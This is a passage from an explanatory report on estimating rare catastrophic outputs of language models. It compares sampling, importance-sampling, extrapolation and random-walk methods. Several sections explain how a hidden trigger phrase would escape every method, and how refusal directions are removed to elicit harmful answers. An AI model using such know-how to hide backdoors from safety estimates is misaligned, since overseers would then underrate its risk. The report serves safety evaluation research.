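The center sees two fundamental problems with modeling activations this way, even with a better objective. One is that working layer by layer discards information about how the network computed each value. For example, let h be a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone with limited computing power. The first layer of a network computes h(x) and passes on both x and h(x). The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match.

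The two layers' values of h(x) always match, so the true probability is 1. But the model of the first layer can't capture the relationship between x and h(x), so it represents h(x) as a coin flip independent of x. The estimator then treats the second layer's h(x) as another independent coin flip and estimates a 0.5 probability that the two match. If a catastrophe required 30 such matches, each with a different function, the estimate would be 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, even though the catastrophe would always occur. To avoid this error, an estimator would have to model all the layers together, so that it could detect that both layers perform the same computation and represent the result only once.

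The other problem is that a probability distribution over all of a network's activations may give some probability to combinations that no input could produce. Suppose the network calculates a value twice and does something catastrophic if the results differ. They never differ, so the true risk is zero. But if the distribution gives mismatches a probability of one in a million, the estimated risk is also one in a million.

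An estimator could instead allow only combinations of activations that some input really produces. Its estimate would then be the exact probability of catastrophe for some distribution over inputs, so it could be above zero only if that distribution included a catastrophic input. For example, suppose a function has an even chance of returning 0 on all N inputs or returning 1 on exactly one of them, and no efficient method can tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it returns 1 is 1/(2N), or 5 × 10⁻¹³ when N is a trillion. An estimator limited to real activations can't give that answer without finding the one input that returns 1, which is the same search problem that makes testing inadequate, so it will generally have to return 0.

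The center's suggested way out is to keep only summary statistics, such as means and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution has them. Christiano and colleagues had already found a difficulty with this. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z. Presuming that the missing value is zero gives

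E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible for the average of a square. Filling in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead gives a sensible 0.42. For covariances this repair takes a manageable amount of computation, but for statistics that involve more variables at once, the paper's authors knew of no efficient equivalent. The same kind of failure can produce a "probability" below 0 or above 1. Rounding it to 0 would avoid the absurdity, but for a tail probability 0 is also the least informative answer.

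## How well can rare outputs of small language models be estimated?

Wu and Hilton compared a very simple heuristic argument, which covers only a language model's last layer, with methods that search for failing inputs. The "failure" in their experiment, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is harmless. It happens when the model gives its highest logit to a chosen target token t, such as "tree". The detector returns 1 in that case, so the tail probability is

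P = P_{x∼D}(M(x) = t).

Any token can be the target, so researchers can collect thousands of rare events. They can measure the true probabilities once, using a lot of compute, and then use these to check estimates that take little compute.

### Setting up the test

The models were three transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on web text and code. Wu and Hilton wrote eight input distributions, each of which draws the token at every position independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces English words in random order. A third produces Python tokens ending in a colon, and a fourth starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capitals and punctuation. The other four are labeled "camel", "if", "spanish" and "icl" (for in-context learning).

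To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted how often each token was the model's top output. For each combination of model and distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computation per estimate as 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. In that many runs, Monte Carlo sampling would produce the most common targets 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times, so its estimate would usually be zero.

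Even in 4.3 billion runs, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ comes up only about four times, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%, as Parulekar and Liu point out. At 10⁻⁸, the error is 15%.

If P̂ is the estimate, its score is the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

This loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of P to P̂, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss whether P is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. With squared error, the most common tokens would determine the result. The loss is also larger for underestimates than for overestimates. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4. For hundredfold errors, the losses are 94 and 3.6.

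Wu and Hilton also wanted a proper scoring rule, one that rewards a forecaster for reporting the average of what they believe. Suppose P is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The average is 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is the right number for calculating the expected number of failures. Squared error on a log scale would instead reward an answer of 10⁻⁷, 50 times lower.

However, an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring. They chose a, b and c to minimize each method's loss, and scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. For Monte Carlo sampling, this amounts to guessing the same probability for every token.

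### Searching for failing inputs

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under D, and let q(x) be its probability under a proposal, a second distribution that researchers design to produce the target more often. Write 1[M(x) = t] for a quantity that is 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Then

P = Σₓ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t]
= Σₓ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]
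= E_{x∼q}[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]].

The second line multiplies and divides by q(x), which is valid as long as the proposal q can produce every input from D that leads to t. Researchers draw N inputs from q, give each one that leads to t a weight of p(x)/q(x), give the rest a weight of zero, and average the weights. Each weight has an expected value of P, so the average is an unbiased estimate of P.

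Suppose P is 10⁻⁹ and the proposal makes every failing input ten million times as likely. Failures then make up 1% of draws, each with a weight of 10⁻⁷. About 655 of 65,536 draws will be failures, which gives a relative error of about 4%. Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of draws would have a relative error of about 12,000%.

Hilton describes the ideal proposal as one that makes all the failing inputs more likely by the same factor. A proposal that concentrates on a few of them can give poor estimates. In the example, suppose the proposal boosts only failing inputs that account for half of P and leaves the rest about as rare as before. Nearly every batch of 65,536 draws will then give an estimate of about P/2. About once in 30,000 batches, one of the other failing inputs will appear with a weight of about 1 and raise the estimate to about 15,000 times P. These rare overestimates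 balance the usual underestimates, so the estimate is still unbiased, but a tester who runs one batch will almost certainly underestimate P. If a batch contains no failing inputs, the estimate is zero.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds of each token separately. At position i, the proposal is

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T),

where sᵢ(xᵢ) estimates how much putting token xᵢ at that position raises the target's logit. The estimate comes from the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as the input changes, averaged over inputs drawn from the proposal. The temperature T controls how far the proposal may move away from D.

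For example, suppose the target is the model's most likely output only when eight specific positions in a string all hold the character "a", and all 16 hexadecimal characters are equally likely at each position. The probability is 16⁻⁸, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If "a" scores 2T higher than the other characters at those positions, the chance of drawing it at each position rises from 6% to 33%. About nine in 65,536 draws would then produce the target, each with a weight of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

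ITGIS fails when tokens matter only in combination. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no token helps on average at either position, so the scores give the proposal nothing to work with. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input by the target's logit, M_t(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because converting the right-hand side into probabilities would require summing it over all possible inputs. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to choose a promising replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule ensures that a long enough walk visits each input in proportion to q(x). Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for writing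 jailbreaks. In the example with matching tokens, changing one token to match the other immediately raises the logit, so the walk can reach such inputs.

### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two methods run the model on random inputs from D, fit a distribution to its internal values, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. They therefore don't need to find an input that produces the target.

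Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton included as a simple baseline, records the target's logit minus the highest logit on each input. This difference is negative unless the target has the highest logit. GLD treats the difference as Gaussian and estimates P from its mean and standard deviation. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, the difference must be six standard deviations above its mean to reach zero, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the estimate would be 25 times higher. A sample of 65,536 inputs measures the standard deviation to within about 0.3%, so the Gaussian assumption is a bigger concern than sampling error. Hilton reports that when the team modeled the logits as Gaussian, the curve fitted the bulk of the data but not the tails.

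Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) grew out of that failure. It uses v, the list of 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. Researchers collect n samples of v and "whiten" them, which means changing coordinates so that every coordinate has the same variance and no two are correlated. They choose one direction in this space and split each sample into a part along that direction and a part across it:

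v⁽ⁱ⁾ = a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾.

If the two parts are independent, the a from one input could just as well have appeared with the b from any other. Combining every a⁽ⁱ⁾ with every b⁽ʲ⁾ therefore turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones, and the estimate is

P̂ = (number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ makes t the top token) / n².

When n is 65,536, that is 4.3 billion synthetic samples, as many samples as Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. For a given b, the values of a that make t the top output satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so after sorting the a's once, QLD can quickly count how many qualify without checking every sample.

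If the target requires an unusually large a and an unusually large b, each of which occurs on one input in 30,000, the sample will contain about two of each. These form about four or five successful pairs among the 4.3 billion, which gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁹. Recombining works only if the rarity is divided between the two parts. If the target depended on a alone, recombining could not produce a larger a than those already in the sample. Wu and Hilton therefore chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t, expecting this to split the contribution roughly equally.

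Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but QLD makes the stronger assumption that they are independent. Suppose a and b are usually zero, each is occasionally large with a random sign, and they are never large on the same input. They are then uncorrelated, and if the model outputs t only when both are large, it never outputs t. QLD will still combine a large a from one input with a large b from another and estimate a positive probability.

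### Which methods did best

On average, both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD barely improved on the best constant guess, which stands in for Monte Carlo sampling. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC's summary of the research, attributes this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens. Results also varied a good deal between input distributions.

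This ranking depends on the constants a, b and c, which nobody can fit without knowing the true probabilities of similar events. Fitting them replaces an estimate of zero with a reasonable guess and removes any consistent bias. The scores therefore measure how informative a method's output is about which tokens are rarer, but the owner of an AI system needs the probability itself.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the raw estimates on the same models, distributions and range of probabilities. They used a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had made QLD look worse. They also added their own method, GA-AMLS. The table gives average losses for the version of the loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. In this version, a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3 and a hundredfold error about 16.

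| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Range across distributions, 4 layers | Seconds per estimate, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 312–1,520 | 72 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 39–1,167 | 132 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 19–91 | 1.3 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 6–134 | 408 |

QLD now beats both importance-sampling methods in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. The exceptions are the in-context learning prompts on the two smaller models, where ITGIS does better. ITGIS still beats MHIS on the one-layer model and loses to it on the four-layer model, as Wu and Hilton found. Importance sampling scores badly mainly because it often finds no failing input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Its losses fall steeply when Parulekar and Liu reduce the penalty for zeros. They corrected QLD and dropped the fit at the same time, so we can't tell from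 their results how the corrected version would have done under the original scoring.

QLD's raw estimates are also inaccurate. They tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. In the one-layer model, QLD's average loss is 139 for the rarest group, which is the loss for an estimate about 5,000 times too high. For the most common group it is 14, the loss for an estimate about 80 times too high. This bias is an advantage if underestimates matter much more than overestimates, and QLD does better than GA-AMLS on losses that weight underestimates heavily.

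GA-AMLS breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how close the target's logit is to the highest logit. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random while keeping every score at or above the last cutoff. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

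The random moves follow a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to ordinary activations, and the shape of its tails matters here too. They tried different tails on 12 target tokens for the hexadecimal inputs. With Gaussian tails, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with only one for the heavier tails used in the main experiments. Both GA-AMLS and QLD can also count combinations of activations that no input could produce, which is one of the problems ARC found with its layer-by-layer framework.

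### Why the researchers still pursue extrapolation

Importance sampling can give a positive estimate only if it finds a failing input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular SHA-256 output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate using the presumption of independence. Wu and Hilton call extrapolation "non-constructive" because it can assign a probability to a failure without producing an example. ARC also hopes that developers could train models to lower such an estimate, which would differ from training on failures that someone has already found.

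David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, considers the experiment a negative result for ARC's approach, because the method based on the presumption of independence performed worse than the baseline. In a reply to the question *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper published this year at ICLR?*, he added that these first experiments were not conclusive. The later rescoring somewhat weakens his objection, since QLD's raw estimates beat those of both search methods.

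But neither ranking is much evidence about whether understanding a model helps to estimate its rare outputs. QLD uses only the last layer and doesn't account for how the earlier layers produced the activations. It also relies on sampled runs, so it isn't a mechanistic estimate. When an audience member asked in what sense QLD looks inside the model, Hilton agreed that the line between methods that do and methods that don't is somewhat arbitrary, because the importance-sampling methods use the model's gradients. Hilton hopes for methods that use the intermediate layers much more, but acknowledged in October 2025 that nobody had shown such methods beating sampling in realistic transformers.

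### How far the test is from a real catastrophe

Drawing every token independently makes the problem easier, because the inputs then contain no correlations. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. These properties may well go together in real prompts, but a researcher can't learn how often they do from the model's weights unless the model has picked up the correlation. According to Matolcsi, ARC's position is that an estimate need not use more information than the model has. Such an estimate may be enough to detect a model that is planning something, but it doesn't give the actual failure rate in use.

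ITGIS requires the input tokens to be independent, and MHIS is much easier to run when they are. GLD and QLD can work with any input distribution, although the experiment didn't test them on realistic text.

The target is also unrealistically simple. If a single token were dangerous, developers could block it with a filter. ARC is more concerned about long outputs and models that carry out plans in the world. The formal definition can cover some of these cases. For example, researchers could define "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. But QLD depends on a simple geometric description of the activations that lead to the target, and a second language model's judgment has no such description.

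Matolcsi offers a harder test, which is to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, writes a response of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because so many unlikely routes lead to that ending. If the model can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

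Sampling methods have more room to improve in the short term. ARC notes that ITGIS and MHIS are fairly simple, and that more advanced methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten them. Researchers have since tried new sampling methods on larger models and safety-related outputs, for example in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026).

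## How are rare failures of large language models estimated?

Researchers have also estimated the probability of rare failures in larger models, including harmful answers to real questions, without first explaining how the models work. Some estimate the probability that a randomly drawn prompt causes a failure. Others fix one prompt and estimate the probability that the model samples a bad answer to it. Both groups study failures or near-failures where these are common and use them to estimate how often rarer failures happen.

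### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one a developer has tested. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the harmful output. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts can roughly estimate Q(1,000), and the method aims to predict values such as Q(100,000).

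They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest scores should follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of Q, the line means that

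−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−b)

for some positive constants b and c. Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. That gives 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for Q(10,000) and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for Q(100,000). So a model whose worst answers were one-in-10,000 accidents in the test would fail about one time in 60 on the worst of 100,000 prompts.

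To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and did this for two released Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

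Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it, but real instructions can take many forms. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of tries.

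The larger sets of prompts were at most three orders of magnitude bigger than the test sets, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. The prompts also came from the same distribution throughout, so the results don't show what happens when users or attackers change their behavior.

### Choosing the prompts

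Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also estimate the probability that a randomly drawn prompt causes a failure. Their method, RARETRAP, requires only sending prompts and reading the answers, so they could apply it to commercial models, where the failure they studied was an answer thousands of tokens long. They draw prompts by using a small open model's internal representation of its vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token strings.

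Like Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS, RARETRAP works in rounds. It starts with 1,000 random prompts. In each round it keeps the 10% with the longest answers, which sets a length cutoff, and refills the set with altered copies whose answers stay above that cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the last 1,000 answers, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long was 0.1³ × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. This took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

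In tests on open models, the estimate varied by up to a factor of 100 depending on which small model defined the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts, not as rates of failure in use. They found that RARETRAP agreed with direct sampling in the four cases where they compared the two methods, but they do not claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

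OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use more realistic prompts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take past conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next response. The rates of misbehavior in these responses helped predict the rates after release. But each response is still an ordinary sample, so if none of *n* responses contains misbehavior, the rule of three only bounds the rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

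### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five open models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always output its most probable token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them with random sampling. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

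Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each question with fewer samples. They sample from a less safe version of the same model. To make this version, they find the direction in the model's activations that separates refusing from complying, and shift the activations toward complying while the model writes.

An answer's weight, the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions, is a product over all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the unsafe version makes every token 5% more likely, a 200-token answer becomes about 17,000 times as likely. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, both versions give each token the same probability, so the ratio stops changing. They use a pilot run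 on 10% of the questions to choose how strongly to push the model, how much to blend and when to switch.

With 1,000 samples per question, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made things up, on 20 questions for each behavior.

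The comparison provides little evidence of the method's accuracy when harmful answers are very rare. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴, then 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time. The comparison excludes questions whose samples contained no harmful answers. A question with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ is therefore included only about 10% of the time, and when it is, the sample frequency treated as the correct value is at least ten times too high. For one question to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 samples can't confirm.

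Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a version that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". Even a perfect estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to a model's failure rate in use, so Angell and colleagues suggest combining estimates for many prompts, as Jones and colleagues do.

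The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on a second model to judge which answers are harmful. It was tested only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Extrapolating between two models

Another approach blends a safe and an unsafe model and measures how the failure rate changes with the mixture. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trace this method, logit-path extrapolation, to work by Pernice and Aranguri earlier that year. Before choosing each token, the blended model combines the two models' logits:

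logits(α) = (1 − α) · logits_unsafe + α · logits_original

Setting α = 1 gives the original model. Researchers measure the failure rate at smaller values of α, where failures are common, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extend it to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.2, 1% at 0.3 and 0.1% at 0.4, the line gives an estimated rate of 10⁻⁹ at α = 1.

A straight line can be expected when the choice between two tokens decides whether an answer is harmful, because the logarithm of the odds between the tokens changes by exactly the same amount with each step in α. For a rare failure, the odds are almost the same as the probability. For longer answers, the straight line is only an observed pattern.

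Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed. They chose harmful prompts that the original model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. Extrapolation sorted the prompts as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling. The thirtyfold saving applies only to sorting prompts, because the score would be the same if every probability estimate were ten times too low. Pernice and Aranguri also note that the method needs a second model in which the failure is more common, and that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

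ALE, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues developed from this idea, gets its unsafe model by exaggerating the reverse of a model's safety fine-tuning. It also needs only one set of labeled answers instead of several. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its slope on a log scale is the average slope of those answers, each weighted by how common it is:

d ln P(α)/dα = average of d ln p_α(y)/dα over sampled answers y that fail

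The two models' token probabilities give the slope for each answer, so a single batch of about 1,000 answers provides both a failure rate and a direction to extend it. ALE also needs a larger number of unlabeled answers to choose α.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B that they had fine-tuned to write more secure code. Of 41 estimated failure rates, the lowest of which were a few in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. They also applied importance sampling to the same batches. Four of the results for longer pieces of code show how the two methods fail differently:

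| Failure rate from direct count | Share of those failures also seen in the amplified batch | Extrapolation, relative to direct count | Importance sampling, relative to direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 100% | 1.52 | 1.05 |

In the first row, the unsafe model produced many insecure programs, but none of those that the original model produced. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval of only 0.8% to 2% of the direct count. The interval doesn't reflect kinds of failure missing from the batch. Extrapolation came close there, but was eight times too low in the second row and five times too high in the third. An auditor couldn't tell which row applied, because finding the share of failures covered requires the direct count that these methods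 are meant to replace.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why importance sampling gives little warning when its estimate is wrong. Answers that the unsafe model rarely produces are usually missing from a batch, so the importance weights in that batch can look similar even when the estimate is wrong. Yang and colleagues train the unsafe model by adjusting its parameters, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They train it on a signal that is related to the failure but easier to measure, rather than on examples of the failure itself. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, the signal might be how likely it is to issue a delete command.

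This method was tested on more than 300 harmless events in GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. The true probabilities were estimated separately for comparison. In the most easily verified group, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, even counting the training it required. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These tests give much stronger evidence about very rare events than a comparison with 10,000 samples. But the signal has to favor every important route to the failure, because the penalty can't restore a route that the signal leaves out.

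### Random walks through possible answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use methods that physicists developed for studying rare changes in molecules. They too fix the prompt and estimate a probability over answers. They study TinyStories-8M, a model with only a few million parameters that writes children's stories. The main "failure" is text that is too hard for children, according to a readability formula based on the lengths of words and sentences.

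If φ(y) is the readability score of a completion y, and p(y) is its probability under the model, they sample from

p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−λφ(y)).

A negative λ makes difficult text more likely. The method samples from this distribution with a random walk, as MHIS does. At each step, it cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. In an example from the researchers' conference slides, the text "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?" scores −3.86. The method accepts a new ending, "radiant and dazzling", which raises the score to 2.26. The next proposal scores 0.91, which gives it an 87% chance of acceptance, but in this example the method rejects it. The researchers run many such walks at different values of λ and combine the results to recover the original probabilities.

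On their slides, Dorman and colleagues report estimating probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. That figure assumes direct sampling would need roughly 10¹⁴ samples, which nobody ran. The published paper compares the walks with about four million direct samples, which contain few or no examples from the tails. When the researchers doubled the length of the walks, some tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, though the researchers think the order of magnitude is probably right.

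Some of the hardest-to-read completions that the walks found repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned them surprisingly high probabilities. A random walk can therefore find an odd kind of output that nobody was looking for, as long as the score rises gradually along the way.

Many safety failures, such as an agent deleting a database, either happen or don't, so they have no such score. Dorman and colleagues say that researchers would need to construct a smoother substitute for this yes-or-no outcome. Yang and colleagues tried the random-walk method on their own events, and it found no examples of those with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the method's small changes, which make isolated groups of answers hard to reach. Applying the method to a safety measure on a larger model is still future work.

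Weighted Ensemble, the sampling method from Liu and colleagues, also doesn't require an unsafe model. It generates many answers at once, pausing periodically to shift more of the sampling to the unfinished answers that look most likely to fail, based on the model's internal activations. The method improved on direct sampling in safety-related tests, but it too depends on warning signs that appear before the failure.

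### A hidden trigger outside the trend

These methods all depend on some connection between rare failures and more common events. Forecasts and logit-path extrapolation extend a measured trend. Importance sampling doesn't assume a trend, but with a practical number of samples it gives a good estimate only if the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the original. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that any extrapolation must rely on assumptions and that testing its performance is extremely difficult in practice.

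A simple mixture shows how the connection can fail. Take the model from the earlier example, whose failure rate follows a straight line down to 10⁻⁹ at α = 1. Now suppose that one prompt in ten million contains a secret phrase, and that both the original and the unsafe model always fail when they see it. Nothing changes on other prompts. Averaged over all prompts, the failure rate in the blended model is

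P(α) = (1 − h) · 10^(1 − 10α) + h, with h = 10⁻⁷.

The first term is the trend and the second is the trigger.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at α = 0.2 | 10% | 10.00001% |
| Failure rate at α = 0.3 | 1% | 1.00001% |
| Failure rate at α = 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.10001% |
| Estimate for the original model | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0004 × 10⁻⁹ |
| True rate for the original model | 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
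| Failures at a billion queries a day | 1 | 101 |

The trigger makes failures about 100 times as common but raises the estimate by only 0.04%. Detecting that difference in the rate at α = 0.4 would take about 100 billion runs. Sampling the original model directly would have a 95% chance of revealing the trigger within 30 million runs.

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues would miss it too. A test of 1,000 prompts has a one-in-10,000 chance of including the phrase. If the phrase is absent, the elicitation probabilities are exactly the same as for a model without the trigger, so the forecast is also the same, whatever curve the researchers fit. This is consistent with extreme value theory, which describes the very top of a distribution. Here that top starts at one prompt in ten million, far beyond the ten highest scores in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set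 may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

Methods that fix the prompt can give correct estimates for every prompt they examine and still miss the trigger, because none of those prompts contains it. RARETRAP does change the prompts, but it needs answers to get worse as it approaches a failure. If a prompt with all but one word of the trigger phrase gets a normal answer, RARETRAP has no signal to guide its search, just as the outputs on nearby inputs don't reveal the secret 64-bit string.

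This kind of error can occur without a planted trigger. The insecure programs in the first row of Reichherzer and colleagues' results came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the amplified batch contained none of them. The good results elsewhere in that study show that many failures follow a trend, but they don't show how many fall outside it, because a separate failure too rare for the direct counts to detect would be missing from both the estimate and the reference.

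A cautious developer could therefore add the rule-of-three limit from ordinary runs without failures to the extrapolated estimate, because that limit also covers hidden triggers. Extrapolation can't lower the limit without evidence that no separate kind of failure exists. With 1,000 test prompts, the limit is 0.3%, three million times the extrapolated 10⁻⁹.

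## Can a random network's weights predict rare outputs better than sampling?

Sampled runs are unlikely to reveal a separate, hidden kind of failure, so evidence that a model has none would have to come from its weights. ARC researchers have started with the simplest case, untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any inputs. For wide, shallow networks, their estimates are more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

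The networks are multilayer perceptrons. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and applies an activation function, such as the ReLU, to each result. The network's width is n, and its depth, L, is the number of hidden layers. The weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The inputs X are independent standard Gaussians, and the task is to estimate the average output, E[M(X)]. If the last step of the network is a detector that outputs 0 or 1, this average is a tail probability.

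Most theory about random networks fixes an input and averages over the weights, which describes a typical network. Here the estimator receives one particular set of weights, and only the inputs vary.

Monte Carlo sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about 1/N on this task. Each run takes time proportional to n², since every layer multiplies by n² weights. Reaching a mean squared error of ε² therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε².

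### Following a distribution through one layer

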